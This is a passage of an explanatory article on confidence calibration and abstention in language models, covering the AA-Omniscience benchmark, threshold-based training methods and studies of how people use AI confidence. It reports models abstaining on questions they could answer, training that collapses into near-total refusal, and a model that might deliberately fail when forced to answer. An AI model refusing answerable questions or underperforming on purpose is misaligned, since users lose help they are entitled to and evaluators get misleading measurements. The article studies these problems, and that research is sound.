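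Some underclaiming does not show up even in a correctly labeled measure. The trivia model that always states 60% has no measured error in either direction, although it underclaims on the easy questions and overclaims on the hard ones. Ranking measures penalize this because a constant confidence ranks no correct answer above a wrong one, so it makes sense to report AUGRC alongside the directional errors. Splitting the questions by difficulty also helps. Tan and colleagues found underclaiming on easy mathematics problems this way.

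### Checking the questions a model declined

A calibration measure has no data on questions a model declines to answer. If the model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above t, a tester can check that its answers are correct more often than t. The tester can then require answers to the declined questions. If those answers are also correct more often than t, the model was abstaining too much.

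Kalai and colleagues' results for GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA allow a rough version of this check. About 43% of the answers the model gave were right. When only correct answers earned credit and the model stopped declining questions, its accuracy over all the questions rose by 5.8 points. If its earlier correct answers stayed correct, those points came from the 63.2% of questions it had declined, so it got about 9% of those right. At a threshold of 50%, the model's abstentions look justified on the whole, but it was too willing to answer the other questions.

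"On the whole" matters because an average can hide a group of needless abstentions. At a threshold of 0.75, the medicines model should decline only the 300 answers with a 40% chance of being right. If it also declines the 300 with an 80% chance, the forced accuracy across all 600 is 60%, still under 75%. It could even decline all 1,000 questions and pass, since 748 of the forced answers (74.8%) would be correct. A tester should therefore look for any identifiable group of declined questions, such as one subject or one level of difficulty, where the forced accuracy is above t.

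The check also requires the model to sincerely try to answer correctly when forced. A model whose training rewarded failure may keep failing when a tester insists on an answer. Its accuracy on forced answers would then be close to zero, so its excessive abstentions would appear well justified.

Scoring the forced round on correctness alone removes the incentive to fail, but it may not undo what the model learned in training. Comparing the model with its version from before abstention training would be more informative. If the earlier version got 40% of the declined questions right and the later one gets 5%, ignorance is unlikely to explain the drop. On multiple-choice questions with four options, blind guessing gets about 25% right, so a much lower score suggests that the model is avoiding the correct answer. The model should also be allowed as much reasoning in the forced round as for an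 ordinary answer.

### AA-Omniscience

A widely followed test of abstention comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original test has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Models have no web access. They are told to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

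The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. This is the threshold rule with t = 0.5. The "hallucination rate" is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

This rate measures how often the model gave a wrong answer among the questions it didn't get right, so a rate of 80% does not mean that 80% of its answers were wrong.

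A model that always abstains has a hallucination rate of zero, the best possible. Its index is also zero, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. They add that such behaviour was rare, since the model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions and the next attempted 65%.

Another flaw in the hallucination rate is that it improves when a model declines questions it would have got right. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong and declines 25. Its rate is 25/50, or 50%. If it also declines 25 of the questions it got right, the rate falls to 25/75, or 33%, while the index drops from 25 to 0, as it should. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without the model's accuracy.

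The page for the current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives results from October 2026. It lists the leaders on each measure separately, but any two of the three figures determine the third. The table combines these results with some from the launch in November 2025. Figures marked with a tilde are calculated and may be off by a few points.

| Model | Edition | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
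|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | ~49% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 39% | 64% | ~0 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2025 | 39% | 81% | ~−10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | 26% | ~−6 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 2026 | ~59% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 2026 | 68% | ~69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 2026 | at most ~49% | 4% | at most 46 |
| Any model that always abstains | either | 0% | 0% | 0 |

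The new edition dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the improvement since 2025 is larger than the table shows. The limits for Gemini 4 Argon are based on the index, where it was not in the top three and third place scored 46.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of the models listed and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, but Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest on the index. Excluding partial answers, about 93% of Gemini 4 Carbon's answers were correct, compared with about 76% of Claude Fable 5.1's, and both are well above the index's 50% threshold. However, Gemini 4 Carbon left more than a third of the questions unanswered or only partly answered. Without forced answers, there is no way to tell whether it would have got most of those right. If so, it could have raised its score by answering them.

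A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, at 1%. Abstaining may well have been the right choice for it, but the rate alone can't distinguish good judgment from a habit of declining to answer. The evidence is better when accuracy changes too. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51% at maximum effort, down from 92%, and that its accuracy rose modestly. Abstaining more often on questions the model could answer would have lowered its accuracy.

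The hallucination rate now also counts towards a broader ranking, the company's Intelligence Index. According to Raschka's *aa intelligence index*, version 5.0 gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the non-hallucination rate. If the company simply adds the two, a model that always abstains gets 5 of the 15 available points, slightly more than GPT-5 would get with its launch figures. At Claude Fable 5.1's figures, turning an abstention into a correct answer would add almost nothing to the score, because each correct answer removes a question from the hallucination rate's denominator, which raises the rate and offsets the gain in accuracy.

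### Which measures catch which fault

The one-sided test in the table is the kind that fails a system only for overconfidence.

| Measure | Overclaiming | Understated confidence | Excess abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-coverage curve, AURC, AUGRC | Only if it changes the order of answers | Only if it changes the order of answers | No |
| Ordinary calibration error | Yes, without the direction | Yes, without the direction | No |
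| Separate errors for each direction | Yes | Yes | No |
| One-sided test | Yes | No | No |
| Accuracy of given answers, against t | Yes, on average | No | No |
| Accuracy of forced answers, against t | No | No | Yes, if attempts are sincere and needless abstentions aren't averaged away |
| Hallucination rate | Partly | No | No; abstaining improves it |
| Omniscience Index | Yes, for t = 0.5, but mixed with knowledge | No | Yes, for t = 0.5, but mixed with knowledge |

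## What does threshold training teach a model?

Threshold training teaches a model to answer or abstain without stating its confidence as a number. Damani and colleagues' abstention-trained model gave poor confidence estimates when later asked for them, but a well-placed abstention also carries information about confidence.

### A separate model for each penalty

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested abstentions at several thresholds with a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They scored responses by the threshold rule and trained a separate model for each wrong-answer penalty.

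One set of runs used Qwen3.5-4B, an openly available model with four billion parameters, and the harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Each trained model attempted 2,538 test problems 16 times. The last column of the table shows how often the model trained without a penalty solved the problems that each of the other models declined in at least half of its attempts.

| Penalty | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy of answers | Unpenalized model's accuracy on declined problems |
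|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% | – |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% | 41.4% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% | 54.8% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% | 75.2% |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half of the wrong answers and reduced correct answers by less than one point. A penalty of 10 removed three quarters of the wrong answers but lowered correct answers by 26 points. The last column works like the forced-answer check, and every figure in it is below the threshold in its row, so on average the models were right to decline.

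That average can hide needless abstentions, and the researchers found some in another experiment. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about islanders who each either always lie or always tell the truth. In three examples they selected, the unpenalized model solved the puzzle in at least 98% of attempts, but the model with a penalty of 10 abstained in 69% to 78% of attempts.

The researchers also read 44 of the abstentions on these puzzles. The model wrote about time or effort in 59% of them, for instance "This is taking too long", and its reasoning had reached an impasse in only 14%. In one case it followed the same path as a correct solution and gave up one step before the end. Training may have taught the model to stop when a puzzle looks long rather than to judge a finished answer. However, the prompt told the model to abstain if it couldn't finish within a length limit, so it may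 just have been following instructions.

### When training ends in silence

The largest penalties made some models abstain on nearly everything. With a penalty of 10, a model trained on medical multiple-choice questions declined 99.6% of them. Abstaining so often may have been reasonable, since the threshold was 91% and none of the other medical models got more than 87% of its answers right.

Abstaining is harder to justify on the logic puzzles. A penalty of 20 means a threshold of 95%, and the model trained with that penalty abstained on every puzzle, scoring zero. But the model trained with a penalty of 10 got over 99% of its answers right, and would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle under the penalty of 20.

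*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains this kind of collapse mathematically. Let x be the probability that a model answers instead of abstaining. How strongly training can change the model's tendency to answer is proportional to x(1 − x), which is 0.25 when x is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when x is 0.01. If answering everything loses points on average, training starts by lowering x, even for questions the model can solve, because the model uses the same internal signals for all of them. Once x is tiny, the model rarely answers and so rarely earns the reward that would raise x again.

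Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but the penalty's pull on x weakens by the same factor. The average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress. In one of Che and colleagues' tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters took no more than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve. Their theorems cover simplified models and don't fully cover ordinary language models.

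A model can avoid collapsing into constant abstention even when answering everything would lose points. With a penalty of 10, the puzzle model's abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% early in training and then fell back to about 10%.

### Five models as a confidence scale

Several threshold-trained models used together can divide questions more finely than a single model, which only sorts them into two groups. Mohamadi and colleagues ran their five mathematics models in order, starting with the strictest and passing each declined problem to the next. Which model answers a problem roughly indicates how confident the answer is. The table's accuracy figures are calculated from the published totals.

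| Model that answers | Expected accuracy | Share of problems | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty 10 | above 91% | 66% | 96% |
| Penalty 5 | 83% to 91% | 22% | 88% |
| Penalty 2 | 67% to 83% | 5% | 83% |
| Penalty 1 | 50% to 67% | 2% | 75% |
| Penalty 0 | below 50% | 5% | 32% |

The order is right, and four of the five figures are within the range the thresholds imply, so threshold training can teach usable confidence. But building this scale took five training runs, and each model provides only one of the scale's dividing lines.

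### A stated probability with the same threshold

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained the same base model with RLCR to state a probability with each answer. They then discarded every answer whose stated probability was below the threshold for a given penalty. The last column shows how many more points per problem the matching Reinforced Hesitation model scored.

| Penalty | RLCR correct | RLCR wrong | RLCR abstained | Advantage of Reinforced Hesitation |
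|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.7% | 11.3% | 0% | −0.003 |
| 1 | 87.3% | 7.4% | 5.3% | 0.015 |
| 2 | 80.9% | 5.8% | 13.2% | 0.044 |
| 5 | 80.9% | 5.8% | 13.3% | 0.040 |
| 10 | 42.7% | 2.6% | 54.7% | 0.186 |

In theory, the two methods should lead to the same decisions if the stated confidence is accurate and the answers are equally good. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that Reinforced Hesitation does better in practice because it trains the decision directly. RLCR has to train the model to estimate an accurate probability, which is harder, and small errors near the threshold then lead to wrong decisions.

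The large gap at a penalty of 10 is partly due to the choice of threshold. Raising it from 0.83 to 0.91 discarded 41% of the RLCR model's answers, and about 92% of those were right, so they were worth keeping even at this penalty. Keeping the threshold at 0.83 would have shrunk the gap from 0.19 to about 0.12. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues found that all of their RLCR model's confidence values had a single decimal place. If a model assigns 0.9 to a large group of correct answers, a threshold of 0.91 discards them all. Choosing the threshold on held-out questions would have made the comparison fairer, though Reinforced Hesitation would probably still have done better.

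### Why one model ignored the threshold

Training a new model for every penalty is expensive, so several groups have tried to train one model that follows a threshold given in the prompt. In an early attempt that failed, Wu and colleagues picked a random threshold t between 0 and 1 for each training question and set the penalty to match. The trained model's abstention rate hardly depended on t. It even declined too many questions at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. The researchers blamed the noise from training on so many thresholds at once.

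Mohamadi and colleagues had slightly more success on MATH. Changing the penalty in the prompt from 0 to 10 changed their single model's abstention rate by 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points between the separate models. They point out that a model that ignores the stated penalty does best by acting as if the penalty were always average. The average in their training was 3.6, which gives a threshold of 0.78. Behaviour suited to an average threshold is too cautious at low thresholds, which could also explain Wu and colleagues' result at t = 0.

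He and colleagues traced the failure to GRPO, the training algorithm Wu and colleagues used. GRPO takes each reward, subtracts the average reward for a group of responses to the same question, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are.

Suppose a group contains only two outcomes, such as abstentions and wrong answers. A share s of the responses get the higher reward H, and the rest get the lower reward L. Then

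average = sH + (1 − s)L

standard deviation = (H − L) · √(s(1 − s))

adjusted lower reward = (L − average) / standard deviation = −√(s/(1 − s)).

The last line no longer depends on H or L. If six of eight responses abstain and two are wrong, each wrong answer gets an adjusted reward of −1.73, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Without the division, each would get −0.75 for a penalty of 1 and −6.75 for a penalty of 9.

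If all eight responses have the same outcome, every adjusted reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The penalty's size has some effect on the adjusted rewards only in groups that include all three of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Such groups were rare in He and colleagues' training runs and became rarer. Sampling 16 responses per question instead of eight didn't solve the problem.

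Che and colleagues independently found that the same division can replace the intended threshold with a different one. When a model abstains so often that a group contains at most one answer, that answer's adjusted reward is the same size whether it is right or wrong, positive if right and negative if wrong. The model then learns to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, whatever penalty the developer chose.

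### Restoring the signal

RLEC, the method from He and colleagues, subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A few questions with strict thresholds could therefore dominate training, because the penalty grows steeply near t = 1.

RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards for a question by (1 − t)ᵇ. Scaling every outcome equally doesn't change which choice is best, so the model should still answer exactly when its chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.9, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 9 when b is 0, and these shrink to 0.1 and 0.9 when b is 1. RLEC raises b steadily from 0 to 1 so that the model gets a strong signal early in training and smaller, steadier updates later.

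The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions, with thresholds from 0 to 0.9, and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy among the answers given rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with earlier methods hardly changed their behaviour. RLEC's 81% is still short of the 90% specified in the strictest prompt.

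When the researchers restored the division, the model again behaved almost identically at different thresholds. This is good evidence for their diagnosis, but removing the division isn't enough. The model also failed to distinguish thresholds when b was 1 throughout training. With b = 1, a correct answer always earns one point more than a wrong one, so the threshold affects learning only in groups that mix answers with abstentions.

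An experiment by Terven and colleagues supports this. They trained Qwen3-14B without the division, using the same rewards as RLEC with b = 1. Raising the threshold in the prompt from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only 2.0 points, compared with 2.2 points in a control whose reward ignored the requested threshold. However, they trained on only 504 questions, so a longer run might have produced a larger effect.

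Mohamadi and colleagues' single model responded weakly to the stated penalty, which is harder to explain because they also left out the division and didn't shrink the penalties. Their prompt gave the penalty in points, while He and colleagues' prompt gave the minimum confidence directly. Giving the minimum confidence may have made the task easier, but nobody has tested the two wordings under otherwise identical training.

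### One threshold-trained model against stated confidence

He and colleagues compared RLEC with RLCR at two model sizes, using ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9. For RLCR, a program discarded answers whose stated confidence was below the threshold. The "shortfall" in the table is how far accuracy among the remaining answers fell below the threshold, averaged over all ten. The score at threshold t is 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and zero for an abstention. The results pool all eight benchmarks.

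| Model size | Method | Average shortfall | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | RLCR | 0.090 | 0.235 |
| 4 billion parameters | RLEC | 0.013 | 0.214 |
| 30 billion parameters | RLCR | 0.025 | 0.236 |
| 30 billion parameters | RLEC | 0.001 | 0.261 |

On the smaller model, RLEC had fewer violations of the threshold than RLCR but a lower score. The difference in violations is probably misleading, because the researchers count a model's accuracy as zero at any threshold where it answers nothing. A model that met every threshold up to 0.8 and declined everything at 0.9 would therefore have an average shortfall of 0.9/10 = 0.090. The small RLCR model has exactly this shortfall, both pooled and on four of the eight benchmarks, so it seems to have been too cautious at the strictest threshold rather than too bold.

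On the larger model, RLEC did better on both measures. Most of its lead in score came from questions that depend on remembered facts. RLCR scored slightly higher on both sets of science questions and on two of the three mathematics sets. The two methods had similar risk-coverage curves, so RLEC was not clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its advantage was that it could be stricter, since the RLCR model answered more questions than RLEC did even at the highest threshold.

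RLEC also gave finer control over abstention than RLCR. On two sets of competition problems, the researchers raised the threshold in steps of 0.01 and sampled 1,024 responses per problem at each step. Abstention rose steadily, even between 0.90 and 0.95, beyond the range used in training. The RLCR model's rounded confidence values allowed at most 11 settings.

Neither method worked well on SimpleQA Verified, a revised set of obscure factual questions. RLEC's average shortfall was 0.38 on the smaller model and 0.37 on the larger one. The larger model got 8.3% of these questions right when it had to answer them all. If 8.3% of its answers had been correct at every threshold, its average shortfall would have been 0.375, barely worse than the 0.368 it achieved. Its score of −0.13 was much better than the −0.37 it would have got by always answering, so it declined many questions. It apparently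 learned to be cautious with this kind of question without learning to tell which answers it knew.

### Decisions that ignore stated confidence

A model that states a probability may still decide badly when to abstain. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models the penalty for a wrong answer, let them abstain, and asked for their confidence. The models' stated confidence stayed about the same across penalties from 0.1 to 100, as it should, because a penalty doesn't change the chance of being right. But the models also kept answering almost everything, even when the penalty was high.

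The mismatch was large on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. At penalties of 10 or more, an answer needs at least a 91% chance of being right to be worth giving. GPT-5-mini's confidence averaged 67%, and only 26% of its decisions were consistent with its stated confidence. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

Applying the threshold to stated confidence from outside the model improved all ten models' scores. GPT-5-mini's average rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale where abstaining scores zero and a wrong answer loses nearly one point. But all ten averages were still negative, so every model would have scored higher by declining every question. On these questions, the gain may come more from the extra abstentions than from the quality of the confidence numbers.

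Mohamadi and colleagues found a similar pattern in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. None abstained on any of 1,273 medical questions, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points. On a set of graduate-level science questions, however, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% without a penalty to 21% with a penalty of 100.

Other evidence suggests that models can use an internal sense of confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) measured four models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions before giving them the option to abstain. The models abstained mainly on questions where their confidence had been low. In Gemma 3 27B, one of the four, the researchers also altered the internal activity associated with confidence. Strengthening it made the model abstain less, and weakening it made the model abstain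 more.

Kumaran and colleagues also told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold, and the models adjusted their abstentions accordingly. Wang and colleagues gave only the penalty, so their models had to work out the threshold as well as apply it. This difference may explain part of the disagreement, but it can't explain all of it, because He and colleagues stated the threshold directly to models trained on correctness alone, and those models hardly responded. In their first abstention test, Kumaran and colleagues also encouraged caution by warning the models that some questions might have no correct answer.

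### Known costs and changing costs

These results favour threshold training when the penalty for an error is known and fixed. Reinforced Hesitation scored higher than RLCR at every penalty above zero, and its models don't need a separate program to turn a confidence score into a decision. RLEC weakens the objection that each new penalty requires a new model.

Stated probabilities are still better when the same answer goes to users as different as the student and the pharmacist. They also avoid the collapse that Che and colleagues describe, because a model that must give an answer and a confidence number in every response can't escape the training signal by declining to answer. Che and colleagues therefore recommend training the model to report its confidence and applying the threshold only once the model is in use. In their experiments, this improved coverage, accuracy and calibration together.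 It also means the model no longer makes the final decision, which deals with the problem that Wang and colleagues found.

The training experiments used models with 1.5 billion to 30 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Size may matter a great deal, since RLEC scored lower than RLCR on the 4-billion-parameter model but higher on the 30-billion-parameter model. He and colleagues also trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences could be luck.

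Both kinds of training need a reliable way to mark answers right or wrong. The researchers used mathematics, logic puzzles, multiple-choice questions and short factual questions, where a program can compare each response with a known answer. Legal advice and research plans are harder to mark, and the SimpleQA results show that a model that abstains well on one kind of question may not do so on another, even when both have checkable answers.

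## What is low and middling confidence worth?

Any target that relaxes its standard at low confidence assumes that errors there do little harm, because people check hesitant answers or ignore them. But a person deciding whether to check an answer needs to know whether its chance of being right is 40% or 4%. Low confidence estimates can therefore matter even to someone who never relies on a hesitant answer without checking it.

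### Leads, searches and referrals

Suppose a reader wants to find the source of a quotation, and a full search takes 60 minutes. A model names a book with 40% confidence, and looking through that book takes 10 minutes. If the reader tries the book first, the search takes 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 46 minutes on average, which is 14 minutes faster than starting with the full search. At 10% confidence, trying the book first would take 10 + 0.9 × 60 = 64 minutes on average, so skipping it would be faster. The reader would miss the useful suggestion if the model abstained below 80% confidence, and couldn't tell which suggestion to try if the model labeled both "unsure".

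The break-even chance here is 10/60, or about 17%. In general, a lead is worth checking when its chance of being right exceeds the effort of checking it divided by the effort of the search it could save. Checking removes most of the harm of a wrong answer, so this threshold can be far below the one for relying on an answer without checking it.

The model might also give 30% confidence to a second book, which is online and takes only 2 minutes to check. Trying the second book first takes 2 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 27 minutes on average, and the opposite order takes about 29. The best order depends on each book's probability divided by the time it takes to check, so knowing which book is more likely isn't enough.

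These numbers don't have to be very accurate. A reader who sees 25% instead of 40% still tries the first book, and a reader who wrongly skips it loses 14 minutes on average. When checks are this quick, the premise that only confident errors do harm is nearly true.

Low confidence can also determine who handles a case. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that looks for animals in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. It scores each photograph from 0 to 1 and refers it to a person if the score falls in a range where the model is less reliable than people. In a test on about 150,000 photographs, the system referred 1,297. The model classified 97.8% of the others correctly, but only 57.7% of those it referred. The researchers estimate that the system would reduce the number of photographs people have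 to look at from 109,000 a month to about 1,000. Because the researchers used data to set the limits of the range, the scores only have to separate the hard cases from the easy ones.

### Putting low confidence into prose

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) made an early objection to abstention. They call it suboptimal because it gives the user no plausible claims or likelihoods. In their example, a model writes a note about a patient who is probably just out of shape (75%) but may have asthma (25%). A doctor who reads only the likelier diagnosis prescribes physical therapy, while one who also sees the 25% chance of asthma screens the patient first.

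Band and colleagues call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts from it. They trained Llama 2 7B, an openly available model, to write such text. Llama first wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and another model merged them into one summary that expressed more confidence in the claims that appeared more often. They trained Llama to imitate these summaries, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. A simulated reader used each paragraph Llama wrote to answer a related question, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the correct answer.

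*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* compared this model with one trained only to be factually correct. Human readers answering trivia questions and simulated readers answering science questions both made much better calibrated forecasts with the new model, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. The forecasts also covered a wide range of confidence instead of clustering at one level. However, the researchers measured forecasts rather than decisions, and they told readers to ignore what they already knew. The results show that a model can express middling confidence in prose and that readers can recover it, which is a necessary step towards better decisions but doesn't guarantee them.

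### When a low number decides

A low probability can be reason enough to act immediately. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a couple who may well move their outdoor wedding indoors if the chance of rain is 30%. For rare but serious harms, a much lower probability can be enough.

Suppose a drug is worth 5 units more to a patient than the next best treatment, and a severe reaction does 100 units of harm. The drug is the better choice if the risk of a reaction is below 5%. Half of the patients have a 1% risk and the other half a 10% risk. A doctor who knows each patient's risk gives the drug only to the first group, who gain an average of 5 − 0.01 × 100 = 4 units. The average gain over all patients is 2 units.

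Suppose the software reports every probability below 0.8 as "unsure". The doctor knows only that the average risk is 5.5%. At that risk the drug loses half a unit on average, so the doctor gives it to nobody and the gain falls to zero. If three quarters of the patients had the low risk, the average would be 3.25%. The doctor would then give everybody the drug, and the high-risk patients would lose 5 units each on average.

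As with the forecast of engine failure, these low numbers are confident claims. A 1% risk of a reaction means 99% confidence in "no reaction", and a 10% risk means 90%. If the software reported that confidence instead of the risk, both numbers would be above 0.8 and would remain visible. Rare harms therefore don't show that a model needs accurate low confidence in its answers. But if a patient's risk is 10% and the software reports 1%, it is overconfident that there will be no reaction. A developer who tolerates errors in all numbers below 0.8 would miss this kind of error, which the target was supposed to prevent.

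When a question has many possible answers, a single confidence number isn't enough. A doctor who knows only that the most likely diagnosis has 75% confidence can't tell whether the other 25% includes anything dangerous.

### How people use a miscalibrated assistant

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence is too low or too high. They asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants chose a city, saw the AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its stated confidence averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third. Participants judged 10 practice photographs and then 30 more, and never learned which answers were right.

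In the table, the disuse rate is how often people rejected correct advice, and the misuse rate is how often they accepted wrong advice. The last column shows how much the AI's help raised accuracy.

| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted | Disuse rate | Misuse rate | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 83% | 30% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 73% | 28% | 11.9 points |
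| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 73% | 41% | 7.2 points |

Underconfidence and overconfidence each removed a large part of the benefit. The underconfident AI's stated confidence stayed between about 45% and 75%, so the loss came from errors in the middle of the scale. Underconfidence also did not lower users' misuse rate relative to the calibrated group.

People without an AI got 65% of these photographs right, which helps explain why middling confidence mattered. Advice with a 70% chance of being right is worth having if the alternative is one's own guess. But in this task, giving a wrong answer did no more harm than missing a right one, so the experiment provides little evidence about settings where confident errors are disastrous.

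In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was underconfident, calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback during the practice round. About three quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI recognized the problem, up from just over a quarter before. Their results hardly improved, with gains of 7.0 points for the underconfident AI and 8.0 for the overconfident one. Participants had become more suspicious of the AI's answers as well as its confidence, although the answers were as accurate as before.

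More practice may help. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people each make 50 judgments about whether an AI was right, using only its stated confidence and getting feedback after each judgment. The AI was right half the time. The table shows how often participants judged correctly.

| AI's confidence | First 10 judgments | Last 10 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
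| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that low confidence meant a likelier answer | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for confidence that was consistently too high or too low. This suggests that consistently understating confidence does little lasting harm to a regular user who soon finds out whether each answer was right. But the conditions were favorable, because the confidence numbers separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer could have used them to judge 97% of the answers correctly.

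People seem to need feedback to judge how much to trust an AI. In the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted to the quality of an AI's advice only when they learned the correct answers. Otherwise, an AI that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Many people who ask a chatbot a question never learn the correct answer, so they can't work out how much to trust its confidence.

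There is also some evidence that overconfidence does more lasting damage. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave people 50 questions about capital cities and an assistant that expressed its confidence in words. Participants gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for choosing to look the answer up. In two of the groups, the assistant expressed the wrong level of confidence in five of the first 20 answers and was calibrated afterwards.

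With the underconfident assistant, people made the right choice 66% of the time in the miscalibrated rounds and 98% of the time later. With the overconfident one, the figures were 76% and 86%. Underconfidence was worse at first, but people recovered from it completely. Each group had only 25 people, and the assistant's behaviour changed partway through. The bias was constant in Li and Steyvers' experiment, which may be why participants adapted equally well to overconfidence and underconfidence.

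### The case for leaving low confidence out

The studies of miscalibrated assistants assume that people read the numbers roughly as intended, but people often treat small probabilities as larger than they are. Nizri and colleagues use a standard formula for this effect, in which people treat a 1% chance like 3.6% and a 10% chance like 17%. In the drug example, a patient with a 2% risk should take the drug, but the risk would feel like almost 6%, which is above the 5% threshold.

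The researchers tested a correction with 30 people for each of five kinds of rain forecast, and ran a similar study on loans. People's decisions followed the forecasts most closely when the researchers both calibrated the forecasts and adjusted the displayed numbers to offset the distortion. But to convey a 10% risk this way, the software must show a little under 5%, which would mislead a computer program or anyone who reads probabilities literally.

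Zhou and colleagues found that nearly 90% of people relied on confident phrases and about 90% looked up answers with clearly doubtful ones, but they disagreed widely about phrases in between. People also relied on plain statements, which express no level of confidence, nearly 90% of the time, so showing a doubtful answer without the doubt would probably lead most people to rely on it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people who read models' ordinary explanations of multiple-choice answers generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

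Some users pay little attention to an AI's confidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, while explanations that cited evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared three levels of detail in uncertainty information with a baseline. People's average confidence in the model's answers was between 3.4 and 3.6 out of 5 in all four conditions.

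Hedges do affect behaviour in other experiments, though the benefit depends on where they appear. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people yes-or-no medical questions. Most had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. When it began half of its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and gave more correct answers. The hedges appeared on both right and wrong answers, but because the AI was so unreliable, almost any encouragement to look elsewhere was likely to help.

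Hedging can do harm when the AI is right. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), hedging lowered people's acceptance of wrong statements from 57% to 41%, and of correct statements hedged by mistake from 87% to 49%. The drop for wrong statements could be due to chance, as could the drop across all correct statements, so the figures are only suggestive.

### Guesses that distract

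People may do better without an uncertain guess, which is a stronger argument for abstention. Bondi and colleagues showed 198 people photographs that their AI system had referred to humans, chosen so that the model's guess was right half the time. People got 58.4% right when they saw no message from the AI and 61.9% right when they were told only that it had referred the photograph, perhaps because they then looked harder. Across the different messages, showing the model's guess lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

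The value of middling confidence depends on how well the user could have guessed without it. A guess that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question contains no information, so it can only distract. A book title with a 40% chance of being right is very informative, because the user would otherwise have to choose among so many books.

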